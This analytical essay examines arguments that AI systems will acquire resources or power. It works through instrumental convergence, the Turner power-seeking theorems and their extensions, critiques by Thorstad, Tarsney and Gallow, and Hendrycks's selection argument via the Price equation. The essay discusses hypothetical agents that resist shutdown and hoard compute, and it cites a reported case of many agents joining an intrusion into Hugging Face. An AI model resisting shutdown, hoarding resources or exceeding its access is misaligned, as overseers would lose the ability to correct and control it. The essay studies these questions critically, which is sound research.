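# Individual-level and population-level predictions in arguments that AI systems will acquire resources

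## Stating what an argument predicts, and about what

In the literature on AI risk, resource acquisition means that an AI system takes or keeps more compute, money, access or influence than its task needs. Several researchers expect advanced systems to do this even if nobody builds them to, and they worry because a system with large resources of its own is hard to correct or switch off. They give two arguments. The first is about a single agent. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather them. The second is about a population of systems. If people copy resource-gathering systems more often than other systems, the resource-gathering ones become common, whatever their individual goals.

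Both arguments tend to end with a claim such as "most advanced AI systems will acquire resources". Anyone checking this claim has to determine whether it is about how an individual agent chooses or about which products spread, because the two require different evidence.

### The argument about a single agent

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave the argument its first influential form. It lists resource acquisition among several "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example in the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists being unplugged because it could then play no more games. It also takes space, time, free energy and matter because they would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it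 no reason to avoid harming others in the process.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credits Omohundro with the idea and names it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals, which they want for their own sake, converge on some of the same instrumental goals, which they want as means. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition if acquiring resources had no relevant downside for the agent, because it could always use more of them to check the count again. Bostrom adds that an agent has less reason to acquire resources, and may not find it worth the effort, if it lacks easy ways to do so or competes with agents of similar power.

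Later authors restate the argument in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A *reward function* assigns each state a number that measures how good the state is for the agent. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy yields a higher expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

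With these terms one can isolate the safest part of the argument, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with extra resources. Suppose every old policy stays available at its old value, so that $\Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2$. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$ and "sup" stands for the best value the agent can attain or approach. A longer menu cannot make the best choice worse. The sign is "at least", though, and a resource may turn out to be worth nothing to a given goal. Real acquisition also takes time and may provoke other people, in which case the old policies do not keep their old values and the inequality no longer applies.

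### The argument about a population

A *population* here is a set of AI systems that exist at the same time, and its members can be sorted into types by any trait that copies inherit. An *acquirer* is a system that shows resource acquisition, and a *light user* is a system that takes only what its task needs. A type's *share* is its fraction of the population, and its *fitness* is the average number of successors its members leave per round of copying. *Selection* is a change in shares that occurs because people, or the systems themselves, copy or keep some types at higher rates than others.

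Suppose a population holds 10 acquirers and 90 light users, with a fitness of 3 for acquirers and 2 for light users. After one round there are 30 acquirers and 180 light users. The acquirers' share rises from 10% to about 14% after one round, 20% after two, and about 56% after six. No system changed its policy, and the increase did not depend on any system wanting it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to the AI industry. Companies and armed forces compete, adopt the agents that work best for them and imitate their rivals' successful designs, and Hendrycks expects agents that gain power to do well in that contest. He uses "fitness" to mean how much an agent propagates, so imitation by a competitor counts as well as literal copying. He gives web browsers as an example outside biology. People downloaded Chrome and abandoned Internet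 Explorer, and rivals then copied Chrome.

Population-level and individual-level arguments have appeared together from the start. Omohundro said in his talk that markets and biological evolution both push agents towards rational behaviour, which is a claim about populations. He added that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI system, he said, would instead look for all its possible weaknesses and repair them in advance, which is a claim about one agent and its reasons.

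### Acquiring and aiming to acquire

An *aim* is a goal that a system represents and acts on. A system can acquire resources without aiming to. For example, an agent might rent servers for a job and never release them because its training rewarded finishing jobs and did not penalize spending. The agent is an acquirer because it keeps more compute than its task needs, but it may not represent getting more servers as a goal.

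Researchers define power-seeking differently, so counts from different sources may not match. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, uses a coding scheme in which power-seeking covers actions "primarily aimed at" more control, influence or surplus resources than short-term survival requires, so coders have to judge an action's purpose. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an action seeks more power than an alternative if it leads, on average, to states from which the agent could achieve a wider range of goals, whatever its purpose. Hendrycks also means behaviour when he calls an AI system selfish, and he compares it to the liver fluke, a parasite that hijacks ants without intending anything.

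Bostrom had a related worry that the word "drive" suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He notes that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file one.

### Four questions to put to a prediction

A prediction may be about one system, a type of system or a whole population, and the meaning of "optimal" depends on which. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives an example with a population of copies of one agent, all facing the same uncertain decision. A certain mixture of actions can be the better rule for the population, even though a copy that follows it earns its reward only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always takes the task action.

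An argument may predict the chance of an action, a share, an average or a total, and these can move in opposite directions. If the share of systems that acquire resources falls from 20% of 100 to 10% of 1,000, the number that do so rises from 20 to 100. An average of ten surplus servers per system could mean that every system hoards ten, or that one in a hundred hoards a thousand and the rest hoard none. Some arguments predict none of these quantities and only rank options by how useful they are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but points out that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that power is a convergent goal does not help to predict what the agent will do. It is more likely to help when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

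**Over which collection does the frequency run?** "Most" means most of something, and "likely" often rests on a frequency too. Four collections turn up in this literature:

- *Possible goals.* "For most goals that an agent could have, extra compute would be useful."
- *Possible training runs.* "Most runs of this training process would produce an acquirer." Work that extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones belongs here; according to a summary in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), it finds that power-seeking can remain likely in trained agents under simplifying assumptions.
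- *Deployed systems*, meaning copies that are actually running somewhere. "About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models", to take a case from the summer of 2026 that *Alignment by Socialization* reports.
- *Occasions on which one system acts.* "This assistant requests more access than it needs in 3 tasks out of 100."

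The frequencies can differ widely. Suppose extra compute would help with 95 of the 100 goals a developer might have chosen, but only 10 of 100 training runs would produce a system that acquires resources. One of those systems is popular with customers, and its copies make up 60% of the assistants in use. Each copy takes surplus compute on one task in fifty. "Most AI systems acquire resources" is then true if it means that acquiring resources would serve most goals, false if it refers to training runs, and true if it refers to deployed systems. It is also false if it refers to tasks. If all assistants handle equally many tasks and the other 40% never take surplus compute, this happens in 1.2% of tasks. Someone who hears that 60% of assistants acquire resources and concludes that their own assistant will take surplus compute on 60% of its tasks has confused a share of assistants with a share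 of tasks. This error is related to the ecological fallacy, in which one infers something about individuals from group figures that are not enough to establish it.

What an argument predicts depends on the period it covers. In the copying example above, the acquirers are a small minority after two rounds and a majority after six. How long six rounds take depends on how fast developers replace their systems. The period also matters for a single agent, which gains little from servers that arrive next month if its goal ends with today's task, but may gain a good deal if its goal runs for years.

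### Three claims, sorted

Bostrom's thesis takes two rows in the table because it contains an inference from one claim to another.

| Claim | About what | Quantity | Collection | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: certain means are useful | Final goals | A rise in the chance of reaching the goal, of no stated size | Possible goals, across many situations | None given |
| Bostrom: agents will pursue those means | Intelligent agents | The chance that an agent pursues the means | "Many" agents, without a word on whether they are possible or actual | None given |
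| Turner and colleagues: most reward functions favour seeking power | Optimal policies in a given environment | A count of reward functions | Possible goals | The agent's whole future, with a discount rate that sets the weight of later rewards |
| Hendrycks: the leading AI agents will be selfish | The most influential agents in a population | A trait of that leading group, which he considers likely | Deployed systems of the future | Generations of AI systems, with no date |

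In his 2012 sentence, Bostrom says that certain means would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a great many possible goals. From this he infers that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization concerns the chance of success across many goals, while Goal Pursuit concerns the chance that many agents will make the attempt. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also notes that Goal Pursuit leaves open how much power the agents would seek. Bostrom is imprecise about how many agents would pursue these means, writing "many" in the thesis and "almost any" in the sentence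 that leads up to it. He expects their pursuit of the means to be predictable, but the particular actions they would choose to be hard to foresee.

Turner and colleagues state in their abstract that in certain environments "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". Here "most" is counted over the distinct reward functions produced by permuting one reward function's values among the states in every possible way. This set is the *orbit* of that reward function, and the theorem compares how many of its members favour one action with how many favour another. The claim is therefore about goals an agent could have, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone ever trains an agent. Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. They define power and prove theorems about it, but resource accumulation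 appears only as a conjecture.

Hendrycks uses "likely" differently. His main claim is that "the most influential AI agents will be selfish", and "likely" describes the chance that events turn out that way, rather than the share of systems that are selfish. Frequencies enter through a supporting claim, that selfish agents propagate faster than others. The "most influential" agents could also be a small group, since a handful of systems might hold most of the influence while the majority use few resources. He measures time in generations and thinks that millions or billions of them could pass within a human lifetime. The argument also includes a claim about single agents, which is that power-seeking agents will succeed by using their power to achieve their goals. This claim would explain why agents that acquire resources have higher fitness, and it needs its own answers to the four questions.

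## Checking what a power-seeking theorem supports

A power-seeking theorem is a proof that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open or gain control. Turner and colleagues proved the best-known one, and Thorstad points out that most later theorems build on their model. The critics discussed below accept the proof but disagree about what it implies for AI systems that people might build. Those implications depend on what the proof counts.

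### The options open to an agent

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The process has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. Turner and colleagues leave out the reward function at first to hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. With a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient.

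An agent that follows a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ passes through a series of states. The *visit distribution* of the policy records how often the agent is in each of them, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state that the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each entry of the visit distribution by the reward of that state and adding the results gives the value of the policy. The environment determines the set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ of all visit distributions that the agent can produce from $s$, and the reward function determines which of them has the highest value.

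Some options are never the unique best choice. For example, if an agent can stay forever in either of two states, alternating between them cannot beat staying in the better one. The proofs don't need to cover such options.

Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The *optimality probability* of an action is the chance that a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ has an optimal policy that takes that action.

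### POWER

Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals for their formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from $s$ when the goal is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it, and averages the rest over goals. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

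Suppose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward at every step, so the formula reduces to the average of one draw and POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the better of two draws, and POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, where the agent can visit the second state only every other step. POWER is then $\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\right)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

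An action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. An agent can seek POWER without having any aim, for example if it chooses its actions by rolling a die. POWER-seeking also differs from resource acquisition. A robot that steps back from a ledge keeps its POWER high without gaining any compute or money.

### Counting goals by orbit

POWER depends heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the shutdown state, then that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a comparison that would hold without a choice of $\mathcal{D}$, so they count over orbits. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions produced by permuting the states. Turner and colleagues write $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ when, in every orbit, at least as many members give $f_1 > f_2$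 as give $f_1 < f_2$. The comparison ignores members for which $f_1 = f_2$. The orbit of a single reward function is a special case.

The theorem requires an environment in which the larger menu *contains a copy* of the smaller one. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every item on the smaller menu into an item on the larger one.

Under this condition, the goals that favor the smaller menu cannot outnumber those that favor the larger one. Suppose that, for some goal, the best item on the smaller menu beats everything on the larger one. If we swap the rewards in the same way as the labels, the larger menu gains an item worth as much as the old winner, while the smaller menu is worth at most what the larger one was worth before. The preference therefore reverses, so each goal that favors the smaller menu is paired with a distinct goal that favors the larger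 one. If the larger menu also has an extra item that is the unique best choice for some goal, the reverse comparison fails, so the majority is strict in at least some orbits.

Turner and colleagues prove two main versions of the result for actions. The first holds at every discount rate, but it requires the menus to match in timing as well as destinations, and they acknowledge that environments rarely have such symmetries. The second, their main theorem, covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Only the long-run pattern of visits to states matters for these agents, so the condition is much easier to meet.

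The result about shutdown follows from the second version. If a model represents shutdown as one terminal state, and the agent could instead end up in several other lasting states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. With the game's rules fixed and its usual score removed, most reward functions still make it optimal to avoid a ghost, because a living player can reach thousands of final states and a dead player only one.

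### One end state or a choice of two

A small example is enough to check the counting. An agent chooses between left, which leads to end state A, and right, which leads to a second choice between end states B and C. The agent stays in its end state forever and is patient enough to care only about which one it reaches. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Optimal first move |
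|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |

Right is optimal in four of the six cases. This 4/6 is a fraction of goals, with each case counted once. It would be a fraction of systems only if the systems' goals were spread evenly over the six cases and every system acted optimally. The POWER value is also 2/3, but it is an expected reward, and the match is a coincidence.

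The result depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the fork itself gives no reward, so an agent that goes right waits one step longer for its reward than one that goes left. Right is then better only if $\gamma$ times the larger of B and C exceeds A. At $\gamma = 0.9$, right is still better in four of the six cases. At $\gamma = 0.5$, right is better in only two, because the agent now goes left when A is 2, since half of 3 is only 1.5.

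Having more options is not enough either. If the choice between B and C becomes a choice between two gambles, one giving an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of C and the other the reverse, right still offers two options and left one. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, going right is still better in four of the six ways of assigning them to the outcomes. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, going left is better in four of the six, because when A is worth 9, the better gamble is worth only 8. Relabelling the outcomes cannot turn the certainty of A into a gamble between B and C, so the right-hand options contain no copy of the left-hand one and the theorem does not apply.

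An action can also lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. Someone who wants to use the theorem to predict an action should therefore check the result about optimal actions, since comparing POWER alone is not enough to determine what an optimal agent does.

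### From optimal policies to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the counting argument depends on *retargetability* rather than optimality. Retargetability is a property of whatever procedure produces the decision.

Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a procedure with setting $\theta$ picks an outcome from the set $X$. The setting could be a utility function, the reward function used in training or a number. The procedure is retargetable from a set $X$ to a set $Y$ if some permutation turns every setting that favours $X$ into one that favours $Y$. If $n$ permutations do this and no two of them produce the same setting, each orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $Y$ as settings that favour $X$. In the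 example above, swapping A's reward with B's or C's gives $n = 2$, and so the ratio of four to two.

An agent that maximizes utility meets this condition, and so does one that picks an end state at random. Turner and Tadepalli give another example, a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6, chooses death if the number is 1 and chooses survival otherwise. It chooses survival under five of its six settings, though it has no goal in any ordinary sense. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

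The next example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can open with any of five actions. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then in each orbit at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. The same is true of jumping compared with the other four. Since this holds for any single option compared with all the rest, the result for shutdown depends heavily on treating shutdown as a single option.

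For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A training process is retargetable if changing the reward function reliably changes where the trained policies end up. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, since a method that can teach many tasks must respond to its reward function. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation that this would lead to real-world systems that take power from people.

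Turner and Tadepalli vary the reward function used in training, but a developer usually has one fixed reward function and wants to know how the trained agent will behave in new situations. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) address this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Many goals fit the same training record because they assign the same rewards to everything that happened in training and differ only elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramár consider an agent that faces a choice involving shutdown in a new situation. They show that swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent could keep returning to changes none of the rewards the agent received in training. The original goal and the swapped one therefore both fit the training data.

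The exchange works because, in their setting, the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, measured from the first reward, so a one-off reward for shutdown would have to exceed 10 to be worth more. If a goal gives shutdown a reward of 12 and the other state a reward of 1, exchanging the two makes shutdown worth 1 and continued operation worth 120. This calculation assumes positive rewards. If every further step brings a negative reward, repetition adds to the agent's losses, and stopping early looks attractive.

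### Premises needed for a prediction about one policy

Someone who cites these results to support the claim "this trained policy will probably acquire resources" has justified only one step of the inference. They still have to say how likely each goal is, and show that the policy pursues a goal at all and that its environment has the required symmetry.

**A measure over goals.** Counting goals in an orbit gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. Unequal weights can reverse the result. If training gives A the highest reward in 90% of runs, then right is optimal in only 10% of runs, even though it is optimal for four of the six goals. Turner and colleagues reply that it may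 be hard to specify the members of an orbit that do not favour bad power-seeking. That could well be true for complicated tasks, but the theorem does not measure this difficulty.

A reward function describes what the trainer reinforces, and a trained network need not represent it or act to maximize it. Turner and Tadepalli concede that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely for a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's 2022 argument that rewards change a network during training, and so affect how it generalizes, but do not ensure that it will keep optimizing reward in new situations. Turner has since gone further and called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

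An agent's limited knowledge also affects which options it can use. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would lead a reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment where one route leads to two end states that are easy to find, and the other leads to three, two of which the agent could reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. The second route has more POWER on the official definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more usable options on the first. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy that the agent knows.

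To see how much this premise matters, suppose there is a 50% chance that a policy pursues a goal drawn evenly from the six in the table, and a 50% chance that it follows habits from training that take it right 10% of the time. The chance that it goes right is then $0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.1$, or about 38%. Only the 2/3 comes from the theorem. If the training process is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, the argument doesn't need to assume that the policy has a goal, but one would have to show that the process is retargetable in the situation at hand.

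**An environment with the symmetry.** Turner and colleagues think the condition for their main theorem holds in many environments used in reinforcement learning, which tend to have regular layouts. For example, a building with three similar rooms offers three similar sets of options. They also warn that irregular randomness can break the symmetry, as the gambles did above, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. Most real tasks are only partly observable, so the original theorem does not cover them, though Turner and Tadepalli's criterion does not require full observability.

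Even with all of this in place, the theorem's conclusion is about options, while the claim it is meant to support is about resources. The link between the two is a conjecture in the original paper. Tarsney partly links them in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that if money, energy or compute makes an agent more effective at pursuing any goal it might have, then acquiring it increases the agent's power in a strong sense. He calls this connection tenuous because it idealizes what resources do. For example, extra servers that bring an audit with them may prevent an agent from doing some things it could otherwise have done.

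### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes, so he does not have to assume that goals are discounted rewards. His "random agent" maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out only indifference between all outcomes. Power is roughly the range of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position allows every lottery that another does and also leaves some room for improvement in every direction, a random agent will choose the first with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

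Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Tarsney quotes his complaint that "power" can be defined so that its usefulness is a tautology, since being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up is never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain a more powerful position. He concedes that real options are rarely nested, with one including every possibility the other offers, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

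Tarsney gives an example of a choice between two branches that power cannot rank, with four possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth prefers the first branch, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which branch a random agent is more likely to take therefore depends on the kinds of utility function that training tends to produce. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

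The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both kinds of agent would want that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. He also leaves open whether an agent might simply dislike seeking power, and when gaining power means taking it from others. It doesn't always, since friends who will each accept any pizza topping that another proposes all have absolute power over the pizza.

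### Permuted goals and the goals that training produces

Thorstad objects to any use of permutations. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the permutations that favour crime but hardly changes the chance that the person will commit one.

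This is a serious objection to reading 4/6 as a probability. The extensions address part of it. Turner and Tadepalli permute the inputs of a training process, which a developer can change, and Krakovna and Kramár consider only goals that the training data fail to rule out. Neither result shows that training is equally likely to produce each remaining goal. A network trained on thousands of examples of accepting correction might generalize to accepting shutdown, even though a goal that favours resisting shutdown would fit the same examples.

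Thorstad's "Dreamland" example concerns how a model divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The effect appears even in the small example. If A is split into three end states that the agent can choose between, there are five end states in total. When these have five different rewards, the highest falls on the left in 72 of the 120 possible assignments, so left is optimal for 60% of them.

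A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then developers might remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. A defender could also say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this second answer reasonable, but observes that a defender who gives it can no longer use the count of states as a guide to what agents value. The theorem holds in either model, but anyone who uses it has to defend their list of states, because a finer or coarser list can reverse the majority.

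Thorstad's remaining objection is that Goal Pursuit does not specify how much power agents are likely to pursue. An argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Avoiding shutdown falls well short of this, since an agent that wants to save whales also has more POWER while it is running. Thorstad adds that a tendency to resist shutdown mainly helps explain why people could not stop an agent already trying to disempower them, and does not show that the agent would try.

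Gallow assigns desires at random and finds that rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this leads to disempowering people, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. Using different methods, Tarsney and Gallow both find that random goals produce some predictable tendencies, but they disagree about whether pursuing power is one of them, partly because they define power differently.

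### What a test of one model can add

An experiment on a trained model does not need a measure over goals. A tester gives the model a task, offers it more compute than the task needs or tells it that a shutdown is coming, and repeats the trial many times. The result is the rate at which one policy seeks power in one kind of situation. This rate is direct evidence about whether that policy will acquire resources, and it does not depend on how many other goals would have favoured doing so.

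Such a rate can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. A model could accept shutdown in all of 1,000 trials even if most goals favour resistance, just as an agent could always go left without contradicting the table above. A high rate of resistance does not confirm the theorem's account of the cause, because the model may instead have learned to remove anything that interrupts a task, including a shutdown command. Running the same task with an equally disruptive event other than shutdown would help to separate these explanations.

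Testing retargetability requires varying the training. One could train six copies of the same network on the left-or-right task, one for each row of the table, and see where each trained policy goes. If the two copies trained with the highest reward on A go left and the other four go right, the training process is retargetable in this environment. If all six go left, the process resembles the procedure that chooses death whatever its setting, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its policies to favour the side with more options. Running the policies in an unfamiliar maze would then show whether they still head for the end state that training rewarded or have only learned to turn left or right.

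## Checking what a selection argument supports

Tests on a trained model can show how often it takes more than it needs, but not how many copies of it people will run, which is what selection arguments are about. These arguments rest on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970 and restated more abstractly in 1985. The members of a population must differ (variation), successors must resemble the systems they derive from (heredity), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential propagation). In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe each condition as necessary for natural selection and the three together as sufficient.

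A selection argument fails when any of its conditions fails. If every assistant on the market keeps surplus servers, copying some assistants faster than others cannot change the share of acquirers. If acquirers sell twice as well but developers train each new system from scratch, and nothing about the old systems affects whether the new ones acquire, the extra sales do not affect the share of acquirers in the next generation. If customers keep acquirers and light users at the same rate, the share can change only by chance or because copies differ from their originals.

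Hendrycks counts heredity as satisfied when developers adapt an earlier system, imitate its behaviour, or reuse its architecture, data and training environments, so exact copying is not required. But the resemblance has to hold for the trait the argument is about. A new model can share its predecessor's architecture and still differ from it in whether it hoards compute.

The conditions also leave the direction of change open. A population in which light users crowd out acquirers meets all three of them.

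### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, expresses the conditions mathematically. Harris (2026) derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* for a population divided into types. Type $n$ has share $x_n$, fitness $f_n$ and a trait value $z_n$, which can be any numerical quantity, such as the number of surplus servers each member holds. The population averages are $\bar z = \sum_n x_n z_n$ for the trait and $\bar f = \sum_n x_n f_n$ for fitness.

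The derivation follows one round of copying. A type with twice the average fitness doubles its share, so type $n$ accounts for a fraction $x_n f_n / \bar f$ of all successors. These successors may differ from their parents, and $z'_n$ stands for their average trait value. The new population average is therefore $\sum_n (x_n f_n/\bar f)\, z'_n$. If we write $z'_n$ as $z_n + (z'_n - z_n)$ and subtract the old average, we get

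$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f} + \sum_n \frac{x_n f_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n - z_n).$$

The covariance, $\sum_n x_n f_n z_n - \bar f\,\bar z$, is positive when types with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The first term on the right is the selection term. The second, which Harris calls the mutation term, measures how far successors differ from their parents, weighting each type by how many successors it leaves. The average can therefore change because some types leave more successors, because successors differ from their parents, or both.

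The equation is an identity, so no observation could refute it, and citing it adds nothing to a forecast. A forecast depends on the fitness values and copying errors that someone puts into the equation, and these can change from one round to the next.

### Ten percent acquirers

Suppose acquirers make up 10% of a population and have fitness 1.1, while light users have fitness 1.0. If $z$ is 1 for an acquirer and 0 for a light user, the average of $z$ is the acquirers' share. Mean fitness is $0.1 \times 1.1 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.01$, and the covariance is $0.11 - 1.01 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. The selection term is $0.009/1.01$, or about 0.0089. With perfect copying, the other term is zero, so the share rises from 10% to about 10.9%.

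Acquirers reach half of the population after about 23 rounds. The population starts with one acquirer for every nine light users, and each round multiplies the ratio of acquirers to light users by 1.1, so the two types are equal in number when $1.1^t = 9$.

If 10% of the copies of acquirers lose the trait, perhaps because developers retrain them, acquirers still leave more successors and the selection term does not change. But acquirers produce 10.89% of all successors, and a tenth of these are now light users, so the copying term is about −0.0109. This loss is larger than the gain from selection, so the share of acquirers falls to 9.8%.

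| Copies of acquirers that lose the trait | Selection term, first round | Copying term, first round | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.89 points | 0 | 10.9% | Approaches 100% |
| 5% | +0.89 points | −0.54 points | 10.3% | Approaches 45% |
| 10% | +0.89 points | −1.09 points | 9.8% | Approaches 0% |

In the middle row, acquirers keep their fitness advantage forever and still never become the majority. All three rows assume that light users never produce acquirers. If they do, acquirers' share can rise without any selection. For example, if both types have equal fitness and 2% of light users' copies become acquirers, the share goes from 10% to 11.8% in one round. The cause would then be how developers make new systems, and anyone who wanted to stop the rise would have to look for a fix there.

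A selection term can be positive even if acquiring does not cause the higher fitness. Suppose customers care only about speed, and fast systems have a fitness of 1.2 and slow ones 1.0. If half of the acquirers are fast and all light users are slow, the acquirers' average fitness is again 1.1, and their share again rises to 10.9%. If developers then make every system fast, the acquirers' advantage disappears, although they acquire as much as before. The calculation also uses a fixed fitness for each type, but fitness would change if an acquirer gained less when other acquirers were around, or if one system's misconduct led customers to drop the whole product line.

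### Shares and motives in Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different agents because companies, armed forces and private users will adapt them to their own purposes and put them under different constraints. He also expects agents to differ in fitness and gives several mechanisms.

One mechanism is that constraints limit an agent's options. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely use its extra options, but it will do better when breaking the law is advantageous. Another mechanism is that a company is more likely to shut down an agent it can switch off easily than one it has built into its daily operations. Hendrycks also expects agents that gain influence and resources to be better at achieving their creators' goals, and so to find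 more users.

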